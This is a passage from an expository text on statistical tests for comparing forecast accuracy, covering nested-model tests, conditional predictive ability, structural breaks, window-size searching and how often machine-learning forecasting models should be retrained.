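In large samples, the distributions of the test statistics depend on Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Clark and McCracken simulated many Brownian paths to get critical values, which they tabulated by the number of extra predictors, the ratio $P/R$ and the estimation window. The tables apply to forecasts one period ahead when the noise has constant variance. At longer horizons, or when the variance changes, the distributions usually depend on features of the data, so the researcher has to simulate critical values for each application.

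The Stata tutorial applies these tests to its inflation forecasts, where adding unemployment lowered the MSFE by about 2%. MSE-F is 1.04, below its 5% critical value of 1.45, so a difference of this size could easily be luck. ENC-F is 1.38, above its critical value of 1.03, which indicates that unemployment contains useful information about inflation. The tutorial's code ignores the signs of the errors when it multiplies $\hat u_1$ by $\hat u_2$. This mistake can only make ENC-F too small, so the corrected value would still exceed the critical value.

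### Clark and West's adjustment

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, offer a simpler method. They estimate how much noise the larger model adds and subtract it from that model's squared errors. For each forecast, the researcher computes

$$f_t=\hat u_1^2-\left[\hat u_2^2-(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2\right],$$

where $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are the two forecasts. The researcher then tests whether the average of $f_t$ is above zero with an ordinary one-sided t-test. In the pure-noise example, the adjustment adds back $H_t^2$ and leaves $2u_{t+1}H_t$, which averages zero.

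Here is the calculation for four forecasts when the small model always predicts 2:

| Outcome | Larger model's forecast | $\hat u_1^2$ | $\hat u_2^2$ | Raw difference | Adjustment | $f_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.64 | −0.55 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
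| Average | | 0.335 | 0.435 | −0.10 | 0.625 | 0.525 |

The larger model has the higher MSFE, but the adjusted difference is positive. Its standard error is 0.287, which gives a t-statistic of 1.83 and a rejection at the 5% level. (Four forecasts are far too few for the normal approximation, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

The adjusted difference also equals $2\hat u_1(\hat y_2-\hat y_1)$, twice the numerator of ENC-F. It is positive whenever the outcome and the larger model's forecast are on the same side of the small model's forecast. In the first row, both were above 2, although the larger model's forecast was too high. A positive average of $f_t$ means that moving slightly from the small model's forecast towards the larger one's would have reduced the MSFE, but moving all the way might not have.

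Clark and West compute the t-statistic in the usual way, although its distribution is not exactly normal. They justify this with Clark and McCracken's simulated tables, which cover 400 rolling-window and 400 expanding-window cases. In all but four cases, the normal critical value for a 10% test gives a true error rate between 5% and 10%. The four exceptions use rolling windows and have error rates very slightly above 10%. Clark and West stress that they have no formal proof.

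They then checked the error rates in 48 sets of simulations, each with 5,000 artificial samples. The data resembled monthly stock returns or quarterly GDP growth, and the extra predictors were worthless. The table shows how often each method wrongly indicated that they were useful.

| Method | Median error rate, 10% test | Median error rate, 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted MSFE difference, normal critical values | 0.8% | 0.3% |
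| Adjusted difference, normal critical values | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Adjusted difference, simulated critical values | 11.5% | 6.1% |
| Adjusted difference, bootstrap | 9.6% | 4.8% |

With normal critical values, the adjusted 10% test had an error rate between 5% and 10% in all 48 sets. The rates were generally closer to 10% with rolling windows than with expanding ones. The bootstrap did slightly better, but Clark and West gave it the correct form of the equations that generated the data, which probably overstates its accuracy.

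The adjustment also makes it easier to detect useful predictors. In one stock-return design with 120 initial months and 360 forecasts, the test at the 10% level detected a useful predictor in 19% of samples with the adjustment and 3% without it. The rate was low even with the adjustment because the predictor reduced the true MSFE by only about 5%. In the GDP design, where the predictors were more informative, the detection rate was above 80% for most sample sizes.

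Clark and West's application to real GDP growth shows how the adjustment can change the conclusion. They compared a model using only past growth with one that adds four lags of an index of economic activity, over 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. With a rolling window of 67 quarters, the larger model's MSFE was 3.93 and the small model's was 3.89. After an adjustment of about 1, the t-statistic was 2.07, strong evidence that the index helps predict growth. With an expanding window, the larger model had the lower MSFE, 3.67 compared with 3.80, and the t-statistic was again 2.07. The index therefore contained useful information in both cases, but a forecaster using the rolling window could not estimate the extra coefficients well enough to benefit from it.

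Other economists have kept looking for tests with normal critical values. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* proposes one that avoids the vanishing variance and also works with highly persistent predictors, which are common in finance.

### Giacomini and White's question

The tests by West, Clark and McCracken compare population-level accuracy, meaning how accurately the models would forecast if their true coefficients were known. For nested models, this amounts to testing whether the extra predictors matter at all. Giacomini and White instead compare whole forecasting methods, so estimation error affects each method's measured accuracy.

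The two approaches can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose a series has mean $\mu$ and noise with variance 1. One forecaster always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average of the latest 100 observations. Predicting zero adds a squared bias of $\mu^2$ to the expected squared error, while estimating the mean adds $1/100$.

| True mean | Does the mean differ from zero? | Expected MSFE of the zero forecast minus that of the rolling average | More accurate method |
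|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | −0.0100 | Zero forecast |
| 0.05 | Yes | −0.0075 | Zero forecast |
| 0.10 | Yes | 0 | Tie |
| 0.20 | Yes | 0.0300 | Rolling average |

With enough data, a population test would reject for every mean except zero. Giacomini and White's null hypothesis of equal accuracy holds only when the mean is 0.10 or −0.10. With a mean of 0.05, both tests should reject, but in favour of different forecasts.

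Giacomini and White's large-sample theory assumes that the number of forecasts grows while the window length stays below a fixed limit. Estimation error then never disappears, so the difference in squared errors keeps a positive variance even when the models are nested. The Diebold–Mariano statistic can therefore be approximately normal. The theory also allows for models that leave out predictors or have the wrong functional form.

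An expanding window violates the limit on window length. As the window grows, the estimates approach the true coefficients, and the vanishing-variance problem can return. The relative accuracy of the methods also changes over time. In the example, the two methods tie at origin 100 when the mean is 0.10, but by origin 400 the expanding average adds only 0.0025 to the expected squared error, while the zero forecast still adds 0.01.

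Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, constructed a case in which two expanding-window forecasts do have the same expected accuracy at every origin. The true mean is zero, and a forecast of $1/\sqrt t$ is compared with the average of all observations so far. Both add $1/t$ to the expected squared error. In large samples, a test with the normal critical value of 1.96 would wrongly reject equal accuracy 16% of the time if the first window covered half the data, and 23% if it covered a tenth.

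Because Giacomini and White's theory limits window length, a researcher can use it to compare a 20-quarter rolling window with a 40-quarter one, but not to compare a rolling window with an expanding one. The population approach doesn't solve this problem. If a model's coefficients are constant, its rolling and expanding estimates approach the same values as the windows grow, so the variance of the difference in squared errors again goes to zero.

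### McCracken's counterexample

Giacomini and White's original theory was meant to cover both fixed and rolling windows. McCracken's *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the forecasts are equally accurate but the test statistic grows without limit. The algebra is in his earlier paper, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (2019).

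It uses the same setting as the example above, but the forecaster estimates the mean once, from the first $R$ observations, and never updates it. Let $a$ be the error in that estimate. The zero forecast's squared error minus the estimated mean's is

$$L_{t+1}=2(\mu+a)u_{t+1}+\mu^2-a^2.$$

If $\mu^2=\sigma^2/R$, the expected value of $a^2$ equals $\mu^2$, so the two forecasts are equally accurate when averaged over many possible histories. But within any single history, $a$ is fixed. As forecasts accumulate, the noise term averages out and leaves $\mu^2-a^2$, which is almost never exactly zero, so the statistic eventually rejects the hypothesis of equal accuracy even though it is true.

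If $R=100$, $\sigma=1$, $\mu=0.1$ and the first 100 observations average 0.3, then $a=0.2$. The average difference approaches $0.01-0.04=-0.03$, and the standard deviation of $L_{t+1}$ is 0.6. If the standard error ignores covariances over time, the test statistic is around −1 after 400 forecasts, −2 after 1,600 and −5 after 10,000.

The counterexample also refutes Diebold's 2015 claim that the Diebold–Mariano statistic must be approximately normal if the loss differences are covariance stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and covariances do not change over time. The differences here satisfy that condition. But the normal approximation also requires the dependence between observations to fade as the time between them grows, and here even distant observations remain related through $a$.

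A rolling window avoids the divergence because its estimation error keeps changing. But consecutive windows share nearly all their data, so the loss differences remain correlated for up to $R-1$ periods, even for one-step forecasts. This makes the long-run variance hard to estimate. In McCracken's simulations of one-step forecasts, a 5% test wrongly rejected 3% to 7% of the time in most cases, but up to 9% with only 25 forecasts. At longer horizons the error rate reached 20% in small samples. In a design based on these simulations, Shin and Schor found that their stricter critical values controlled the error rate better.

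The test also often misses real differences in accuracy. When McCracken changed the window length so that the forecasts were no longer equally accurate, the test usually rejected equal accuracy in fewer than 20% of samples unless there were 1,000 forecasts, which would require 250 years of quarterly data.

### Equal accuracy in every period

Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test, whose null hypothesis is that current information does not help predict which forecast will do better next period. If the test rejects this hypothesis, a forecaster may benefit from switching between methods, for example by using a short window when recent errors have been large.

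Zhu and Timmermann showed how restrictive this hypothesis is. For forecasts $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ and outcome $y$, the difference in squared errors is

$$(\hat y_1+\hat y_2-2y)(\hat y_1-\hat y_2).$$

At the forecast origin, only $y$ is unknown. If the forecasts differ, the expected difference in their squared errors is zero only when the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. If one model forecasts inflation of 2% and the other 3%, expected inflation must be 2.5%. The same must hold in every period, so expected inflation would have to change whenever estimation errors moved the midpoint between the forecasts.

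Zhu and Timmermann concluded in their June 8, 2020 version that the hypothesis cannot hold when the forecasts use estimated coefficients. In their revised version, they say only that it fails "in many situations" and give artificial examples in which it holds. In one, the outcome's expected value is the average of two moving averages, and each forecaster uses one of them.

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (McCracken, 2020) then gave an example with an estimated mean. The expected outcome is always half the average of the latest $R$ observations, so it is halfway between a forecast of zero and the rolling average. McCracken considers such a process very unlikely in economic data. He also points out that if expected inflation is always halfway between the forecasts of banks A and B, it cannot also be halfway between those of A and C unless B and C always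 agree.

If the hypothesis is almost certainly false, a researcher learns little from rejecting it. The test would still be useful if it reliably detected when one forecast had a predictable advantage, but McCracken found that its power was typically low.

These objections do not apply to the unconditional hypothesis, which requires only that the forecasts be equally accurate on average. Here Zhu and Timmermann criticise the choice of standard error. The conditional hypothesis implies that one-step loss differences are uncorrelated over time, so its test can use a simple standard error. The unconditional hypothesis allows them to be correlated. Zhu and Timmermann simulated a case in which a zero forecast and a 10-observation rolling average were equally accurate on average, with strongly skewed noise and 200 forecasts. With the simple standard error, a 5% test rejected 17% of the time. The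 usual correction for correlation reduced this only to 15%.

They recommend splitting the forecasts into a few blocks, averaging the loss differences within each block, and applying a t-test to the block averages. With two blocks, the error rate fell to 5%. However, a t-test on two averages rejects at the 5% level only if the statistic exceeds 12.7, so it will detect only very clear differences. Using more blocks lowers that threshold but makes the block averages less independent.

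### Clark and McCracken's finite-sample test

Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, developed a test of equal accuracy with estimated coefficients that also works with expanding windows. They assume that the coefficients on the extra predictors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt R$, which preserves the trade-off between bias and noise in large samples, as in their theory of local breaks.

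In the example of a zero forecast and an estimated mean, a rolling window again produces a tie when $\mu^2=\sigma^2/R$. With an expanding window, the forecasts tie on average over the whole forecast period when

$$\mu^2=\frac{\sigma^2\ln(1+P/R)}{P}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, 100 initial observations and 100 forecasts, the zero forecast and the estimated mean are equally accurate on average when the true mean is 0.10 with a rolling window, or 0.083 with an expanding one. The expanding window needs a smaller mean because its estimate becomes more precise over time. At that mean, the zero forecast is more accurate at first, and the estimated mean is more accurate later. With 400 forecasts instead of 100, the true mean needed for a tie with the expanding window falls to 0.063.

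The researcher calculates MSE-F or MSE-t as before but needs new critical values, because the tables assume the extra coefficients are zero. Clark and McCracken obtain these critical values with a bootstrap, which generates artificial data under the assumption that the two models forecast equally well. In their simulations, the procedure had accurate error rates and good power. They applied it to US stock returns and core inflation.

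The method requires linear models estimated by least squares. It also assumes that the coefficients stay constant, so it does not cover the structural breaks that lead many forecasters to choose a rolling window.

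## How breaks and window choice change the verdict

Economists often find that a predictor fits the historical record well but does not improve out-of-sample forecasts. In a 2002 working paper, published in revised form in 2005, Clark and McCracken showed that structural breaks can produce this pattern. A predictor tends to pass an in-sample test, which uses the whole record at once, if it helped during any large part of that record. The result of an out-of-sample test also depends on when the predictor helped.

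### A mean that disappears or appears

Clark and McCracken's simplest example compares a forecast of zero with a forecast equal to the average of all observations so far. Suppose there are 200 observations with a noise variance of 1, and forecasting begins after the first 67. The true mean is 0.5 for the first 100 observations and zero afterwards.

The average of the whole series is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.07, so the in-sample t-statistic is about 3.5. The t-statistic would be the same if the mean had been zero in the first half and 0.5 in the second, because an average does not depend on the order of the observations.

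The order of the two means affects how well the expanding average forecasts. Up to observation 100, it correctly predicts about 0.5, which lowers the sum of squared errors by 8.3 compared with always predicting zero. After the break, the average still includes the old observations, so its forecast falls only slowly, from 0.5 to 0.25. This raises the sum by 12.6. Estimation noise adds another 1.1, so the expanding average does worse overall by 5.4. If the mean had been zero first and 0.5 later, the expanding average would have done better by 11.3.

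More generally, let $\alpha$ be the non-zero mean, $T$ the number of observations, $\lambda$ the share of them before the first forecast and $\lambda_B$ the share before the break. If the break comes after forecasting begins, the expected advantage of the expanding average, leaving out estimation noise, is about

$$T\alpha^2(\lambda_B^2-\lambda)\quad\text{or}\quad T\alpha^2(1-\lambda_B)^2.$$

The first expression applies when the mean returns to zero, and it is positive only if $\lambda_B$ exceeds $\sqrt\lambda$, which here means a break after observation 116. The second applies when the mean becomes non-zero and is always positive. If the mean returns to zero before forecasting begins, the expanding average always does worse.

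With an expanding window, the zero forecast beats the estimated mean on these data, but a rolling window can reverse the result. A 67-period window has dropped all the pre-break observations by 67 periods after the break, so they raise the sum of squared errors by only 5.7. Estimation noise adds another 2.0, and the rolling average narrowly beats the zero forecast, by about 0.5.

### How often the tests detect the predictor

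Clark and McCracken simulated this example 10,000 times with an expanding window. The table shows how often each 5% test favoured the estimated mean over the zero forecast.

| Mean | In-sample | MSE-F | MSE-t | ENC-F | ENC-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then zero after observation 50 | 41% | 2% | 1% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.5, then zero after observation 100 | 94% | 15% | 6% | 89% | 65% |
| 0.5, then zero after observation 150 | 100% | 84% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
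| Zero, then 0.5 after observation 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero, then 0.5 after observation 100 | 94% | 93% | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| Zero, then 0.5 after observation 150 | 41% | 46% | 54% | 30% | 48% |

The encompassing tests, ENC-F and ENC-t, are less sensitive to outdated forecasts than the tests of equal MSFE. When the small model always predicts zero, the numerator of ENC-F is the average product of the outcome and the larger model's forecast. Once the mean has returned to zero, this product averages zero, however inaccurate the larger model's forecast is. Forecasts made after the break therefore don't offset the earlier evidence in the predictor's favour.

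Clark and McCracken conclude that the F-type tests are often more powerful than the more widely used t-type tests. In large samples, the F-type statistics grow in proportion to the sample size, while the t-type statistics grow in proportion to its square root. The F-type tests have a clear advantage when the mean disappears, but the t-type tests do better in the last row of the table, where the mean has only recently appeared.

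A high rejection rate is also not always desirable. In another version, the mean returns to zero after observation 150 and forecasting begins after observation 167, so the mean is zero throughout the forecast period. ENC-F still rejects in 35% of samples, compared with 7% for MSE-F. The critical values for ENC-F assume that the larger model's forecasts are close to zero, but the outdated average it uses stays above 0.37, which magnifies the noise in the statistic. These rejections are false alarms for someone who wants to know whether the mean still differs from zero, though they are correct if the question is whether it ever did.

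### Interest rates, share prices and output

Clark and McCracken then looked at two real predictors in quarterly US data from 1954 to 2000. They used the spread between ten-year and one-year interest rates to forecast GDP growth, and growth in the S&P 500 share index to forecast growth in industrial production. Both predictors were highly significant in the full sample. The table gives the MSFEs of expanding-window forecasts with and without the predictor. The models also use the previous quarter's growth in output.

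| Forecast | 1971–85, without | 1971–85, with | 1986–2000, without | 1986–2000, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, interest-rate spread | 19.3 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Industrial production, share prices | 60.2 | 50.8 | 7.7 | 11.8 |

In 1971–85 each predictor cut the MSFE by about a sixth, and the improvement was significant in every test. In 1986–2000 the spread raised the MSFE by 61% and share prices by 53%.

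Break tests date a change in both relationships to the first half of 1984. The coefficient on the spread fell from 2.04 to 0.35, which is not significantly different from zero. The coefficient on share prices also fell, from 0.149 to 0.039, but stayed more than two standard errors above zero. This explains why the encompassing tests still found useful information in share prices after 1985 but none in the spread. An expanding window kept the coefficient on share prices too high, so the forecasts were poor even though share prices retained some predictive value.

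To check whether the breaks could account for these results, Clark and McCracken simulated data from the estimated models. With constant coefficients, the spread was useful by the MSE-F test in 75% of artificial samples for 1971–85 and 80% for 1986–2000. With the estimated breaks, the figures were 96% and 1%. The actual statistic for 1986–2000 was below nearly all the values from the stable model, but near the middle of those from the model with breaks. Clark and McCracken estimated the breaks from the same data they wanted to explain, which partly accounts for the good match, so the stable model's failure to match is more informative.

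### The case for in-sample tests

If a predictor's effect is constant, testing it out of sample wastes data. Hansen and Timmermann (2012) formalized this for nested models and expanding windows in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*. In large samples, apart from a correction for estimation noise, the usual out-of-sample statistic equals the in-sample Wald statistic for the full sample minus the one for the data before the first forecast.

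If the mean is constant at 0.2 and the noise variance is 1, the Wald statistic is about 8 with all 200 observations and 2.7 with the first 67. The out-of-sample comparison uses only the difference, 5.3, which discards about a third of the evidence. Diebold concluded in a blog post that, at least in the settings Hansen and Timmermann consider, comparing models out of sample reduces power and "delivers no extra benefit".

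The same subtraction explains Clark and McCracken's formulas. When the mean returns to zero after observation 100, the Wald statistic is about 17 at observation 67 and 12.5 at the end, so the difference is negative. An out-of-sample comparison therefore shows whether the evidence for a predictor has grown since forecasting began. A full-sample test does not show this, and a researcher needs the information to know whether the predictor still helps.

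In-sample tests do not always have more power, either. If the mean becomes 0.5 after observation 150 and forecasting begins after observation 167, MSE-F detects it in 68% of samples and the ordinary in-sample test in 41%. An in-sample test by Barbara Rossi that allows for breaks detects it in 84%. But Rossi's test also rejects in 99% of samples when the mean drops to zero halfway through, so a rejection does not show that the predictor is still useful.

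A researcher could also run an ordinary in-sample test on recent data only. When Clark and McCracken did this for 1986–2000, the spread was insignificant and share prices were significant, as the encompassing tests had indicated. The in-sample tests could not measure forecast accuracy, however, and the forecasts showed that share prices made predictions worse despite being significant. Clark and McCracken accept that in-sample tests will often be more powerful for detecting whether a predictor helped at any point in history.

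Rossi defends out-of-sample evaluation as a protection against overfitting and searching through many specifications. The protection is incomplete because a researcher can also search through out-of-sample results.

### Searching over window lengths

Exchange rate studies have used estimation windows of 93 to 216 months or 42 to 104 quarters. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, measured how often trying several lengths and reporting the best produces a false finding. They simulated samples of 200 observations in which an extra predictor was worthless. With a single window, a 5% test wrongly indicated that the predictor was useful in 5% to 7% of samples. Picking the best of five windows raised this to 15%, and picking the best of all lengths from 30 to 170 raised it to 20%.

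Five independent tests would give a false finding 23% of the time. The rate is lower here because different windows share much of the same data. The problem remains in very large samples, where searching over windows between 15% and 85% of the data gave false findings about 10% of the time for nested models with one extra predictor, and 26% for non-nested models.

Rossi and Inoue also simulated the opposite error, with a predictor that helped only during the first 80 of 200 observations. A test with a 40-observation window detected the benefit in 90% of samples, but a test with an 80-observation window did so in only 23%. The longer window uses all of the first 80 observations for its first estimate, so forecasting begins just as the predictor stops helping. The window length therefore affects both how much data goes into each estimate and which part of history the forecasts cover.

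Rossi and Inoue's solution is to compute the test statistic for every window length in a range, normally 15% to 85% of the sample, and then take either the largest value or the average. They derived critical values that account for searching across window lengths. With rolling windows and two extra coefficients, the 5% critical value of ENC-F rises from 3.72 for a single 120-month window in their application to 7.19 for the largest value over all windows. In the simulation with the short-lived predictor, the test using the largest value detected the predictor in 94% of samples, and the test using the average detected it in 65%.

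Giacomini and White's hypothesis needs different treatment, because two methods that are equally accurate at one window length usually differ in accuracy at another. In the earlier example, a rolling average is as accurate as a zero forecast only when the window has $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ observations. Rossi and Inoue therefore take the smallest statistic in absolute value across window lengths, and reject only if it is too large to be consistent with equal accuracy.

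They applied the tests for nested models to monthly dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 2008. The benchmark was a forecast of no change, which economic models have struggled to beat since work by Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff in 1983. One competing model used the difference between two countries' interest rates. The other used differences in inflation and in output relative to trend, which central banks respond to when they set interest rates. The table shows how many countries had results significant at the 5% level.

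| Test | Interest-rate model (8 countries) | Inflation and output model (9 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Single window of 120 months | 2 | 2 |
| Largest value over all windows | 6 | 7 |
| Average over all windows | 1 | 3 |

The evidence for the models was much stronger with the largest value, even after the correction for searching. Most of it came from short windows, as one would expect if the relationships keep changing. The weaker results for the average show that the predictive power depended on the window. Because these are encompassing tests, a rejection does not mean that a model's forecasts had a lower MSFE than the no-change forecast. It also does not mean that a forecaster could have known the right window in advance.

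### Choosing where forecasting begins

A forecaster who uses an expanding window has no window length to vary, but must still choose the date of the first forecast. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, showed that searching over this date also produces many false findings. In a 2011 draft, they reported that this search can more than triple the rejection rates of conventional tests.

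False findings are most likely when the evaluation period is short, perhaps partly because changing the starting date then affects the test statistic more. If loss differences are independent over time, the test statistics for the last $P_1$ and the last $P_2$ forecasts have a correlation of about $\sqrt{P_1/P_2}$, where $P_1$ is the smaller number. This correlation is 0.95 for the last 90 and 100 forecasts, so moving the starting date by ten periods makes little difference. It is only 0.71 for the last 10 and 20, so the same move gives the researcher something much closer to a new, independent test.

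Tests of real predictive ability, by contrast, have the most power when the evaluation period is long. Both findings are reasons to start the forecasts early, although the first estimates will then be noisy. Hansen and Timmermann also propose a test that stays valid when the researcher has considered several starting dates. In their applications to stock returns and inflation, the conclusion could depend critically on how they split the sample.

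### Tracking accuracy over time

A correction for searching still leaves one verdict for the whole period. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed the fluctuation test in 2010 to show when one forecast was better than another. As Rossi describes it, the researcher

1. calculates the difference between the two forecasts' squared errors in each period;
2. computes a t-statistic for the average difference over $m$ consecutive forecasts, and repeats this for every such stretch;
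3. compares the largest of these statistics with a critical value that allows for the number of stretches examined.

The window of $m$ forecasts is separate from the estimation window. It determines which errors the researcher averages but does not affect the forecasts.

Suppose a model's squared errors average 0.5 less than a benchmark's over 50 forecasts and 0.5 more over the next 50. The Diebold–Mariano statistic for all 100 forecasts is zero. If the long-run standard deviation of the differences is 1, the statistic is about 3.5 for the first 50 forecasts and −3.5 for the last 50.

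Rossi found a similar reversal for the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over the whole period, the interest-rate model and the forecast of no change had almost the same average error (0.0249 and 0.0245). The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

The same offsetting can hide bias in a single forecast. US inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and mostly too high in the two decades after 1980. These errors cancelled out over the whole period, so an ordinary test for bias gave p-values of about 0.8. A version of the fluctuation test rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

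The fluctuation test works best for gradual changes in relative accuracy. Giacomini and Rossi proposed another test for a single large reversal. It checks each possible date and estimates when the reversal happened. Both tests can detect a change only after enough forecasts have accumulated. If the fluctuation test uses stretches of 50 forecasts centred on each date, the latest date it can assess is about 25 forecasts ago.

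### Updating can hide a breakdown

A related problem is detecting whether a single model's forecasts have deteriorated. In 2009, Giacomini and Rossi proposed a test that compares a model's average out-of-sample loss with its average loss in the estimation sample. Perron and Yamamoto showed that, with a fixed window, this test checks for a change in average loss at the date when forecasting begins. It can therefore miss a breakdown that happens at another time. They proposed tests that search for the date of the breakdown, and argued that all such tests should use forecasts from a fixed window.

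In the twelve-observation example, the fixed window's errors stayed large after the break, while the rolling window's shrank to zero. An expanding window's errors also shrink after a break, but more slowly than a rolling window's. If a coefficient rises from 0 to 1 halfway through 200 observations, and the noise and the predictor both have a variance of 1, the expanding window's expected squared error jumps from 1 to 2 at the break and is still about 1.25 at the end. These figures ignore estimation noise.

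The difference between the schemes can be extreme when the model includes past values of the outcome. Perron and Yamamoto simulated 150 observations whose mean shifted halfway through, and forecast them with a model that included the previous observation. The table shows how often their recommended test detected a change in accuracy at the 5% level.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations of the noise | Fixed | Expanding | Rolling |
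|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 28% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 89% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 12% | 12% |

With no shift, the test rejected in 8% to 11% of samples. An expanding or rolling window therefore made a shift of ten standard deviations almost undetectable. When an estimation window contains a large shift in the mean, least squares pushes the coefficient on the previous observation towards 1. The model then predicts roughly no change between periods, so it makes one very large error at the break and reasonable forecasts afterwards. That error looks like an outlier in the test rather than a lasting change.

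Perron and Yamamoto found part of this pattern in real data. They forecast the US equity premium twelve months ahead with a model that included its current value. One of their tests strongly rejected stable accuracy with a fixed window but not with a rolling or expanding one. The test they recommend rejected it in all three cases, with a much larger statistic for the fixed window.

A forecaster can therefore publish forecasts from a rolling window or a combination, and use forecasts from a fixed window to detect breaks. This works only if the relationship was stable during the fixed window's estimation period. If the fixed-window forecasts get worse, the published ones may not have, since updating may have corrected them. Squared errors can also rise because the economy has become more volatile, as Perron and Yamamoto point out, in which case the model may still be the best one available.

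## How often to re-estimate: evidence from machine-learning forecasts

In the rolling and expanding schemes described so far, forecasters re-estimate the model at every forecast origin. For a regression with a few coefficients, this takes a fraction of a second. For a retailer that forecasts sales of thousands of products with a neural network, each re-estimation can take hours of paid computing, so the retailer may prefer to re-estimate only once a month or once a year.

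How often to re-estimate is a separate choice from how much data to keep. In machine learning, re-estimation is usually called retraining. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a fixed schedule, from informed retraining, which happens only when a monitoring program detects a change in the data. A forecaster can use either with a rolling or an expanding window.

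### A yearly schedule

Suppose a forecaster has monthly data and a 60-month window, and re-estimates the model every twelve months.

| Forecast origin | Rolling, re-estimated monthly | Rolling, re-estimated yearly | Expanding, re-estimated yearly | Age of the yearly estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1–60 | 1–60 | 1–60 | 0 months |
| 61 | 2–61 | 1–60 | 1–60 | 1 month |
| 71 | 12–71 | 1–60 | 1–60 | 11 months |
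| 72 | 13–72 | 13–72 | 1–72 | 0 months |

The yearly estimates are 5.5 months old on average, although, as with a fixed window, only the coefficients are out of date.

If the forecast is a simple average and the mean never changes, an old rolling estimate is as good as a new one, because both average 60 observations. If the mean drifts by 0.01 a month and the noise variance is 1, re-estimating yearly instead of monthly raises the average squared error from estimating the mean from 0.110 to 0.147, and the MSFE by about 3%.

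After a sudden shift, frequent re-estimation helps much less when the window is long. Suppose the mean shifts just after origin 60. By origin 71, a forecaster who re-estimates monthly has 11 new observations in a 60-month window, so the forecast misses 82% of the shift. With a 12-month window, it would miss only 8%. A forecaster who re-estimates yearly, and last did so at origin 60, would miss the whole shift with either window.

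### Retail sales

The largest recent experiments on retraining frequency use retail data. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten models on data from two forecasting competitions, M5 (daily sales of Walmart products) and VN1 (weekly sales by online retailers). The models were a linear regression, four methods that combine decision trees, and five neural networks. All were "global" models, each trained on all the series together. Two of the slowest ran only on the smaller VN1 data.

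Zanotti used an expanding window and tried ten retraining intervals, from one week to a full year without retraining.

| | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 28,298 daily | 15,053 weekly |
| Test period | 364 days | 52 weeks |
| Forecast horizon | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Estimated computing cost, weekly retraining | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Estimated computing cost, no retraining | $250,000 | $15,000 |
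| Best interval on average, point forecasts | 3–4 weeks | 8–10 weeks |
| Best interval on average, probability forecasts | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The costs are averages across models for a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores. Retraining every two weeks instead of weekly roughly halved the computing time, and retraining monthly often cut it by 75%. For neural networks on the M5 data, the reduction levelled off at about 50%.

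Less frequent retraining had little effect on point forecasts. On M5, differences in accuracy between retraining intervals were not statistically significant, and on VN1, some longer intervals gave significantly better forecasts than weekly retraining. Zanotti puts the loss of accuracy below 5% even with no retraining, although CatBoost, a tree-based method, was less stable than the rest. Forecasts of the range of outcomes were more sensitive to retraining frequency. On M5, they became steadily less accurate as the interval grew, by up to 5% or 6%, but the loss was not significant for intervals of up to a month or two.

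The best intervals in the table are less informative than they look, because Zanotti picked the best one for each series after seeing the results. When accuracy barely depends on the interval, which one comes out best is largely a matter of chance.

Zanotti attributes the results to stable demand, since neither dataset had marked trends or drift. Two features of the design probably contributed too. The M5 series had at least two years of daily data, so another week added less than 1% to the training set. The models also used recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts could follow a change in the level of demand even when the coefficients were old. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about retraining after a structural break, and none about rolling windows.

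*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) added 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, which cover finance, industry and other fields. The loss of accuracy for global models again stayed below 5%. Less frequent retraining also made most models' point forecasts for a given date change less from one forecast origin to the next, which matters to a business that has already ordered stock.

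Zanotti fitted exponential smoothing to each M5 series separately, and it became steadily less accurate the less often it was retrained. An earlier study by Spiliotis and Petropoulos found no such harm for the same family of models, so the evidence on models fitted to single series is mixed. Zanotti's third study, *The cost of ensembling* (2025), found that averages of several global models also lost little accuracy when retrained less often, but it used the same M5 and VN1 data, so it is not independent evidence.

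### Retraining when the data change

Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, studied server data from the Dutch bank ING, which contained real changes. They forecast processor and memory use two weeks ahead for eight machines (16 series covering about nine months). They compared monthly retraining with retraining only when a detector found that features of the series, such as variance and autocorrelation, had changed. Each retraining used all the data so far.

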